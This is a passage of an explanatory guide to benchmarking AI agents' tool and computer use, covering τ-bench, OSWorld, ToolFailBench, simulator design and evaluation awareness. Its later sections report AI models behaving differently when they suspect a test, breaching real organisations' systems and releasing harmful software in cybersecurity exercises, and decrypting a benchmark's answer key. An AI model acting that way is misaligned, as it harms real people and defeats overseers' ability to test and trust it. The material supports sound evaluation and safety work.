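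Later versions of BFCL test more than single calls. Version 3 added multi-turn tasks in which software tracks how each call changes the environment. Some of these tasks withhold a function that the model needs. Version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format, according to *BFCL-v4*, a page in the documentation of the testing tool EvalScope, which lists 22 subsets in all. An overall BFCL score can therefore average very different abilities, so a report should name the version and the subsets.

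### Serving a customer under a policy

A customer-service model also has to find out what the customer wants and act only when the rules allow it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this in two simulated businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The model under test receives a policy document and a set of tools. The shop has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the first model can't see.

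The tools' code enforces some of the rules. If the model submits a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters. A test of whether the model follows the policy has to use rules like the baggage allowance, which the tools don't enforce.

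In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis. According to her script, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

In one possible successful run, Mei asks for both changes. The model uses read-only calls to find her order and the bottle's price, $54.04. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. The model looks up the cheapest bed and chair and calculates that exchanging them would save $41.64. It gives her the two figures, she chooses the return, and it asks her to confirm. When she agrees, the model calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The order's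 status changes to "return requested", and the simulated customer ends the conversation.

The scorer then computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the task's reference database, in which the return is the only change. The second is 1 if the model's messages to Mei include the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Both are 1, so the run passes.

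If the model had exchanged the bed and chair instead, the run would fail because the database would be wrong. It would also fail if the model made the return but never mentioned $41.64, or rounded it to $42, even though Mei probably wouldn't mind the rounding. But the run would still pass if the model made the return without waiting for her to confirm, which the policy requires. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A tester who wants to check for consent has to define an unconfirmed return as a forbidden call and look for it in the traces.

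The end state is even less informative when the model should refuse. If a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the database should stay unchanged, so a model that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks.

Sierra, the customer-service AI company that developed τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the 114 phone-support tasks that τ²-bench adds, in which the simulated customer also has tools. The model can't change the settings on the customer's phone, so it has to talk the customer through the fix. This is closer to real technical support, but failures are harder to attribute because the model may have given poor instructions or the customer may have followed good ones badly.

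The next version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, followed in March 2026 with a banking domain, a voice test and corrections to the older tasks. In the banking domain, the model has to search 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, for the policy that applies. Some of its tools appear only in those documents. To settle a disputed payment, it might have to find the right dispute policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks. When the testers gave models the exact documents needed, the best result was still only 40%, so most of the failures did not come from the search.

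The voice test is a good example of changing only one feature. It reuses 278 of the text tasks, with the same tools, policies and scorer, but replaces typing with speech. Text models without extended reasoning passed about 54% of tasks. Voice systems passed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. The systems often misheard a name or email address, so they could not verify the caller and never reached the request. A low voice score is therefore weak evidence that a system handles policies badly.

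Researchers outside Sierra have also extended the family. *J-tau* (2026) rebuilds the test in Japanese instead of machine-translating it, and reports that the English original still contains some invalid tasks. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the model must build a working service agent for a simulated client, which tests software development skills more than customer service skills.

### Working across many real services

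The τ-bench databases are small and artificial. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) connects models to real software instead. Its benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks spanning 32 applications and 604 tools, mostly through servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The applications include Google Calendar, the note-taking service Notion and the data warehouse Snowflake. Where the team could not easily fill a commercial service with accounts and data, they ran an open-source equivalent on their own machines.

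In one task, the model has to grade a programming assignment. It reads the emails in which students submitted their work, downloads the Python files, runs each one, and enters a mark of 10 in the course software if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. Some students submitted more than once, and only the latest file counts. In another task, the model gets a vague instruction to update a table of job candidates from their CVs. It has to infer the format from the existing rows and check elsewhere in Notion which jobs are still open.

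Each task has its own script that checks the outcome, sometimes against live information such as train times. The team's harness, built on OpenAI's Agents SDK, allows up to 100 turns. It connects only the servers a task needs but includes every tool on them, an average of about 70 per task. A model therefore has to ignore many irrelevant tools, though it doesn't have to find the right application among all 32.

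At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 38.6%, averaged over three attempts per task, but it succeeded on all three attempts in only 20.4% of tasks. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort did not help. Failed calls predicted success poorly, perhaps because an error message can show the model how the tool works, so counting errors in the traces would be a bad substitute for checking the result. These scores are a year old, and GPT-5.4 has since reached at least 54%.

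MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench also use real servers. Li and colleagues compare these rivals with their own benchmark, Toolathlon, so their criteria naturally favour its design.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Servers | Typical tool-calling turns | Checks the end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | More than 40 | 3 to 6 | No |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 70 | 5.6 | No |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 32 | 26.8 | Yes |

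The turn counts for LiveMCPBench and Toolathlon are averages for Claude Sonnet 4. A typical MCP-Atlas task requires a few calls across several applications, so the benchmark suits testing whether a model can use a wide range of services for short jobs. LiveMCPBench has the largest collection of servers, which makes it the natural choice for testing whether a model can find the right tool. A judge model scores its runs. Neither MCP-Atlas nor LiveMCPBench scores a customer's records, so neither is a good basis for claiming that the model left them in the correct condition.

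### Operating a whole computer

Much software has no tools that a developer can attach to a model, so some systems use a computer as a person does. They receive screenshots and output mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. OSWorld, released by the research group XLANG Lab in April 2024, tests this on a complete desktop in a virtual machine. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each task as an instruction, a saved state of the machine and a script that inspects the machine at the end. One instruction is to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" setting. The full set has 369 tasks, but according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, testers may leave out eight that depend on Google Drive.

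People passed 72.36% of the tasks in the original OSWorld study, compared with 12.24% for the best model, according to figures Steel.dev compiled. XLANG Lab announced a revised edition, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Leading models now score well above the human figure on the revised edition, but its tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these short jobs with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the model has to file an expenses claim by following a PDF guide, finding the amounts in receipts and bank records, and recovering an employee number from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the model is working on it. If the evidence doesn't add up, the model should ask the user, played by another language model, before submitting. The benchmark includes 31 self-hosted imitation websites,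 so that the pages don't change between tests.

Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which are used to calculate two scores. The partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit that the model earns. The binary score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. A task with 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints correct gets 96% towards the partial score and nothing towards the binary score. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but a binary score of only 20.6%. Leaderboards differ in which score they show. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the binary score, for example, while many announcements quote the partial score.

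The step limit matters as much. These partial scores come from the *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), compiled by Yutori, which sells a computer-use model.

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.3 | 39.8 | 49.1 |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 26 points at 150 steps, and the two are level at 500. But GPT-5.5 could make several tool calls in one step, while Claude Opus 4.7 made one call per step in these runs, so the same step limit allowed GPT-5.5 more actions. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks with batched calls and 13.9% without them, a difference of about five tasks, which is too few to be conclusive. Its partial score hardly changed.

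The separate checks for side effects on some tasks may be the most useful feature for behavioural testing. In one run, a model successfully uploaded a software project but also published a secret access key that was in one of the project's files. In another, the model downloaded 372 MB of audio to a machine with about 398 MB of free space, and the disk was then full. Ordinary scoring of the finished work could miss both problems.

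### Finding where tool use fails

None of these success rates shows whether a model failed because it never called the tool or because it ignored the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 1,000 single-question tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model has nine tools in each field, which all return values that Soni prepared in advance.

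In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, which returns a value chosen to differ from the one the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The answer then shows whether the model used the result or called the tool and ignored it. On the first pass, the model decides whether to call a tool. The harness then adds the prepared result and forbids further calls while the model writes its answer, so the test doesn't cover retries or chains of calls.

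Each run gets one label, and four of the labels describe failures in using tools:

- Tool-Skip means that the task needed a tool and the model made no valid call that the harness executed.
- Result-Ignore means that the model called the tool but did not use what it returned.
- Output-Fabrication means that the model called the tool and then added invented details, such as a date or a statistic that the tool never supplied.
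- Unnecessary-Tool-Use means that the model called a tool for a question it should have answered directly.

The last label applies to the other 250 tasks, which are controls that ask for general knowledge, such as how dollar-cost averaging (investing a fixed sum at regular intervals) works. The same nine tools stay connected, because without them the model could not make a needless call and the controls would test only its knowledge. If the benchmark had no controls, a model that called a tool in response to everything could appear to use tools well.

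Soni reported results for 19 models in July 2026, and the table shows six of them. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and they add up to 100 apart from rounding. The last two are percentages of the controls.

| Model | Correct use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented output | Needless call | Correct direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
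| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen2.5-72B had almost the same rate of correct use, but GPT-5.4-Mini ignored tool results more than twice as often, and Qwen2.5-72B skipped more tool calls. A developer would fix these two problems in different ways. Seventeen of the models made needless calls on fewer than 2% of controls, while the two Llama models made them on most. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on controls was 89 percentage points lower than that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size.

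Soni attributes the Llama result to the model family. That is plausible, but the study used only one harness, so it can't rule out a quirk in how the serving software formatted the Llama models' tools. Soni left three other models out of the ranking, one because of a formatting fault that garbled its output. Another, GLM-4-9B, made no executed calls on the tasks that needed a tool. In several cases it still gave plausible figures and worded its answer as if it had used one, which could be detected only from the trace.

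The Tool-Skip rates also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on 98% of the controls, yet it apparently skipped one on 21% of the tasks where it was necessary, which is odd. The two judge models, which vote on the label along with a rule-based classifier, are told to count a run as a skip if the model did not call the expected tool, even if it called a different one. This may partly explain the result, since some "skips" could be wrong choices among the nine tools. A tester can check this by reading the traces.

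Soni also gave the models explicit instructions about tools. In the finance prompt, for instance, Soni describes the tool's result as "ground truth", tells the model to report it even if it contradicts what the model remembers, and lists the kinds of question that don't need a tool. The benchmark therefore measures how well models follow such instructions. It doesn't show whether a model would trust a tool without being told to, or whether it would sensibly doubt a faulty one. Even with these instructions, the typical model, excluding the two Llamas, ignored the tool's result on 12.2% of finance tasks, compared with 0.7% of cybersecurity tasks, according to the rule-based classifier. Soni suggests that remembered share prices compete more strongly with the tool's figures, but the finance traps may have been easier to fall into.

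The results don't cover the leading models of late 2026, so the 86.3% doesn't show the highest score current models can reach. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) complements the benchmark by altering the user's request, the tool's description or the tool's output, and recording the first stage at which the call goes wrong.

### Leading scores in late 2026

| Benchmark | Leading scores (%) | Date | Harness |
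|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench, banking | Qwen3.8 Max 51.3, Grok 4.6 50.7, Muse Spark 1.3 50.5 | 1 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's own runs |
| OSWorld-Verified, any system | Intelligence-Indeed Agent 90.2 | 7 August 2026 | The agent's own |
| OSWorld-Verified, no coding actions | Claude Fable 5 86.0 | 1 August 2026 | Screenshots, 100 steps, one run |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | Claude Fable 5.1 77.9, GPT-6 Astra 72.6 | 3 September 2026 | 500 steps, but different task sets and grading |

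The banking scores come from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs independently of the models' developers. The best score has doubled since March and still leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the top three scores are within a point of each other, so the benchmark does not currently identify a single best model.

The first version of OSWorld no longer usefully separates the best systems. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several models exceed the human baseline, and scores in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) are so high that the remaining failures may be due as much to the tasks or the harness as to the models. BFCL's single-turn tasks have a similar problem, since *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* already reported that leading models excelled at them. The older τ-bench tasks are nearly saturated too, as text models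 with extended reasoning passed about 85% of them in March 2026. All three benchmarks can still catch faults in a small model or a new harness.

OSWorld 2.0 separates systems, but the five-point gap at the top does not come from a fair comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that work offline, and notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and modified grading. On the offline subset with the official settings, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points behind GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on that subset and 62.7% on the leaderboard, so changing the conditions can move a score by more than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

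### Matching the benchmark to the purpose

| Purpose | Benchmark | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| See whether a model or harness produces valid calls | BFCL, single-turn subsets | Free-text arguments that the scorer may reject wrongly |
| Test whether a model follows a policy with a customer | τ-bench shop, airline and phone support | Traces, for actions without confirmation |
| Test whether it can find and apply the policy | τ³-bench banking | Results with and without the right documents supplied |
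| Test short jobs across many services, or the search for a tool | MCP-Atlas or LiveMCPBench | The judge's accuracy, since neither scores end states |
| Test long office tasks across applications | Toolathlon | Success on every attempt as well as on average |
| Test work through a screen | OSWorld 2.0 | Both scores, the step limit and side effects |
| Find out why tool use fails | ToolFailBench | Wrong tool choices labelled as skips |

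## Building the test environment

Published benchmarks come with an environment, but a tester who writes new tasks has to build one. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its assistant refuses refunds that the policy doesn't allow. If the tester connects `issue_refund` to the live payment system, every failure gives away real money. If the tool is an obvious fake, the model may behave differently than it would with a real customer.

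### What answers the tool calls

A fixed mock returns a response that the tester wrote in advance. For example, `issue_refund` might return "Refund confirmed" whatever order number the model enters. ToolFailBench uses this method, which also suits studies of refusals, since they often need to measure only whether the model attempts a call. But a fixed mock doesn't keep track of earlier calls. If the model issues a refund and then calls `get_order` to check, the record still shows the order as unrefunded, and the model may issue a second refund.

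A coded simulator is a program that keeps track of changes, as the database in τ-bench does. A refund, for example, changes what later lookups return, and the tester can restore the starting data before each run. But someone has to write the program, and it reproduces only the rules and errors its author knew about.

A second language model can also simulate the tools. It reads a description of the scenario, receives each tool call and writes a plausible result. Evaluators can try hundreds of scenarios quickly this way, because they don't have to program each tool. But the second model's results may be inconsistent, such as pricing the same kettle at £34 in one result and £39 in the next.

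Live services avoid these errors, but they are hard to use for testing personal applications such as Slack and Instagram. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MCP-Persona* that the tests need accounts with private data, that these accounts take a lot of work to set up, and that other researchers can't easily obtain the same accounts in the same condition.

| What answers | Realism | Repeatability | Safety |
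|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mock | Poor once the model checks its own work | Same result every time | No outside effects |
| Coded simulator | Depends on how well the code matches the service | Same results from the same starting data | No outside effects if the machine is isolated |
| Language model | Covers any tool, but can contradict itself | Results vary between runs | No outside effects from the invented tools |
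| Live service | Highest | Data and software change | Mistakes affect real people, money and accounts |

A tester can mix these options, for example by letting the assistant search the shop's real policy pages while a simulator handles the refunds.

Engineers who train robots in simulation call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same definition to language models:

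$$G = \psi_s - \psi_r$$

Here $\psi_s$ is the system's score in simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same measure in reality. If the assistant handles 95% of simulated refunds correctly and 85% of real ones, the gap is 10 points. A gap of zero doesn't prove the simulation is accurate, because it may be too easy in some ways and too strict in others.

The gap can come from what the model reads, which tools it can choose, how the environment responds, or what counts as success. In an example of the first from Liu and colleagues, users wrote in Chinese instead of English. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in an argument in Chinese when the software expected English. These errors would not have appeared in a simulator with only English-speaking customers.

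### Checking a simulator against the real service

Documentation seldom lists everything a service will reject, so Wang and colleagues built their simulators from observed behaviour. They set up test accounts on 12 real servers for personal applications, wrote valid calls by hand and ran them. A language model then altered the calls to cause errors, such as by leaving out a required field or giving two contradictory arguments. The researchers recorded how the real services responded, and a language model used these records to write a Python program for each tool. The programs share a store of user data, so one tool can find a calendar event that another created.

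To check the method, the researchers took 50 real interactions with Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar application, half of which had succeeded and half failed. They reconstructed the account's state as it was before each interaction and loaded it into the simulator, which might otherwise reject a valid call because its data didn't include the right person.

| Simulator written from | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Agreement with Lark |
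|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Observed calls and responses | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The documentation-only simulator rejected more than half of the valid calls, partly because it enforced restrictions that Lark doesn't have. A model tested in it would have lost marks for correct work. Accepting invalid calls is just as damaging. In one task, the model has to use a colleague's phone number to look up her internal user ID before making her the host of a meeting. Weaker models often enter the phone number itself, and a simulator that accepted it would hide that mistake.

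The 94% comes from a single application, and with 50 interactions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. Because the researchers reconstructed the starting state, the check tests the tools' logic but not whether the invented accounts resemble real ones. A simulator's errors also compound over a long run, so 94% agreement on single calls may be too low for tasks with many calls. A tester who repeats this check should use interactions that were not used to write the simulator.

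### Adding the faults of real software

A simulator that copies how a service behaves when nothing goes wrong can still be too easy. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds 22 kinds of fault to 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks. It links each kind to a problem that developers had reported in real software or to a published study. In one report, two servers offered tools with the same name and the program froze. In another, a program with no time limit waited forever for a slow tool.

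The researchers tested 21 models. Most were small open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and one was OpenAI's o4-mini. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

| What the fault changes | Example | Typical loss | o4-mini's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | A typing error in the request | Under 5 | 4.9 |
| Choice of tools | An extra tool with the same name | 10 to 20 | 15.7 |
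| Information for choosing a tool | "Fast" in the name of the wrong tool | About 40 | 32.6 |
| Result of the first call | A timeout | About 30 | 27.6 |

When tool names were misleading, models tended to pick the tool that sounded fast or cheap, even when its description listed a higher cost. To test how models handled errors in the result, the harness intercepted the model's first call, returned an error message and scored what the model did next. When one 3-billion-parameter model failed this test, it gave up without another call 47% of the time and made a wrong call in nearly all other cases. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to these errors, compared with 29 for Qwen3-8B.

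These losses don't predict performance in ordinary use, because every altered task contained a fault. If one task in 50 had a timeout, a 30-point loss on those tasks would reduce the overall score by 0.6 points. The results also don't cover long runs or the leading models of late 2026.

*AgentRobustBench* gives full marks for calling the correct tool again after any error, including one that denies permission. If `issue_refund` returns an authorisation error, it may be better for the assistant to tell a member of staff than to try again. A tester building a behavioural test can reuse the benchmark's faults but write a different scoring rule for each one.

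### Simulated users and real people

The customer is part of the environment too. A language model can play thousands of customers cheaply, as it does in τ-bench. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how closely such simulators resemble people. They recruited 451 adults to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, each in a separate conversation. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The service model was always GPT-5.2, so only the person or model playing the customer changed.

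The researchers combined their comparisons into an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four cover the customer's behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, clarification, and reactions to errors. Another covers how often the service model succeeds, and the last covers the ratings that customers give afterwards. For each behaviour, the researchers compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

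$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of only 6.7.

Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7 on the index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulators were generally too polite and too helpful. A person might say she wants to return something, then wait for the assistant to ask for details, while a simulator often supplies a name, email address and order number in its opening message. Simulators also complained less when things went wrong.

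The service model succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did. Four models that developers had trained specially to imitate users or behave like people produced lower rates, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to these models' trouble following the complicated scripts. A simulator that lowers the success rate is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

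Better prompts alone may not fix the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to adopt some of the human habits they had observed. Some features moved closer to people's, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human comparison is also limited, because the participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, playing a part with none of their own money at stake. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then asking people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the service models rank differently with people than with simulators, the tester should not rely on the simulated ranking for claims about real customers.

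### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. A model can become suspicious when a tool returns implausible data, such as shop records in which every customer ordered at exactly noon, or a refund confirmation number of 12345. It may even identify the specific benchmark, as one model did with BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions.

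When a model suspects it is being tested, it is harder to infer from the test how it will behave in use. For example, a shop's assistant might issue improper refunds 20% of the time when it takes a customer to be real, and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the tester will measure a rate of $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$, while the rate in the live shop could be close to 20%. More runs would make the 3.8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the live rate.

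There is some direct evidence that models can behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to take a shortcut and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and the model may have read the extra line as a hint to behave well.

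Evaluation awareness is common in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time. The percentages measure different things, and neither shows how much the model's behaviour changed, which cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating.

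Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools. They then showed another copy of the tested model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about 50% of the time.

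They also had judge models score how much the tested model voiced suspicion during the audit. This probably underestimates awareness, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The win rate is more likely to overestimate it, because the question prompts the model to look for differences.

In their main method, critique refinement, a copy of the tested model criticises each draft of the auditor's next move and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the more convincing version. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of revision, and a knockout contest decided which one to use.

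For coding tests, the researchers also ran the tested model inside a real product, such as Claude Code. The product supplied real instructions and tool descriptions, but the auditor still invented the tool results. The table shows realism win rates in percent.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit | Critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | Real coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
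| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Every figure rose but stayed far below 50%. The gains from the real harness were statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Copies of the tested model both chose the edits and judged the result, so some of the improvement from critique refinement may reflect that model's own idea of realism. However, judges outside the editing loop found that voiced suspicion also fell, which suggests that the improvement was at least partly genuine.

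Realism also changed what the audits found. Ordinary audits tended to state a harmful request openly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the harm emerged gradually during routine work, the model went along with it more often. GPT-5.5 scored better in the realistic audits, largely because these audits no longer provoked drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Some of its audits had also drifted away from the behaviour the researchers wanted to test. Testers who make a scenario more believable therefore need to check that it still contains the original temptation.

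### When a model mistakes reality for a test

Conversely, a model can mistake real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such cases on 30 July, and Anthropic added a fourth on 9 September. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. The prompts described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and Claude Mythos 5 also released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

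In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, since the models appeared to believe what the prompts had told them. By September, it had judged this too generous. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same tool results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

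Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although it usually continued when the researchers reran parts of the incident.

In a separate incident, UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning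 describes the situation as simulated.

Anyone building a test environment should check what it is connected to rather than rely on the prompt or the intended settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the environment should be able to reach only the service that runs the model, and the access keys should stay outside it. In the refund test, the tester could send a harmless request from inside the environment to their own server and confirm that it never arrives. They should also confirm that `issue_refund` uses a test account that can't move money.

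Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A false claim gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that a system is real. The instruction still applies even if someone has left the connection open. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions.

Evaluators should confirm before the test that the task has a solution, because a model that can't finish a task by the intended route may look for another. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a misconfiguration. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

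A monitor should compare the model's actions with the permitted scope and stop the run if any action falls outside it. A later review of the trace can find an improper payment but can't prevent it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets the standard that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

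## Keeping the answers away from a system that can search

Cutting off outside connections also keeps a test's answers out of reach, unless someone has left them inside the environment. But a test of web research needs the web, where copies of many published tests are easy to find. A system that finds the answers online can get full marks without doing the work the test was meant to measure.

### Leaks in training and leaks during the test

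Training contamination occurs when a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data. It can affect a model without tools, which may remember the answers. Search-time contamination occurs during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as retrieving clues to an answer that come from the test set.

Suppose the shop posts its 100 test refunds online, along with the correct decisions. A model later trained on that page may remember the decisions. Even a model trained before the page existed might find it during the test if it has a search tool.

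Turning off search prevents only search-time contamination, so a score without tools isn't necessarily a clean baseline. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a test of eleven models without search tools. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. It may have seen the questions in training or learned the underlying facts from ordinary web pages. The same researchers built *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which counters this with time-bound questions that they keep refreshing.

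### BrowseComp and Claude Opus 4.6

OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects from politics to entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to verify. The developers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. An invented question might ask for the title of a short-lived television series, given the decade, the lead actor's previous job and the town where the crew filmed it. The title could take hours to find but only minutes to check. Short answers make scoring simple, but one leaked line is enough to reveal the whole answer.

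The published answers are encrypted, so an ordinary search doesn't return them as readable text. But anyone who runs the test has to be able to decrypt them, so encryption prevents accidental discovery better than it prevents deliberate attempts to find the answers. It also doesn't protect against readable copies that other people post.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving the software it uses to detect cheating. In the highest-scoring set-up, where one copy of the model assigned research to subagents, Anthropic found that the model had solved 11 of the 1,266 problems in unintended ways. The system card does not separate these 11 into ordinary leaks and cases in which the model recognised the benchmark. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the model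 identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight of them, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best run without subagents, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

A quarter of a point hardly changes an estimate of how well the model searches. But in a behavioural test, even a single attempt by the model to find the answer key may be the most important result.

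### How often searches turn up the answers

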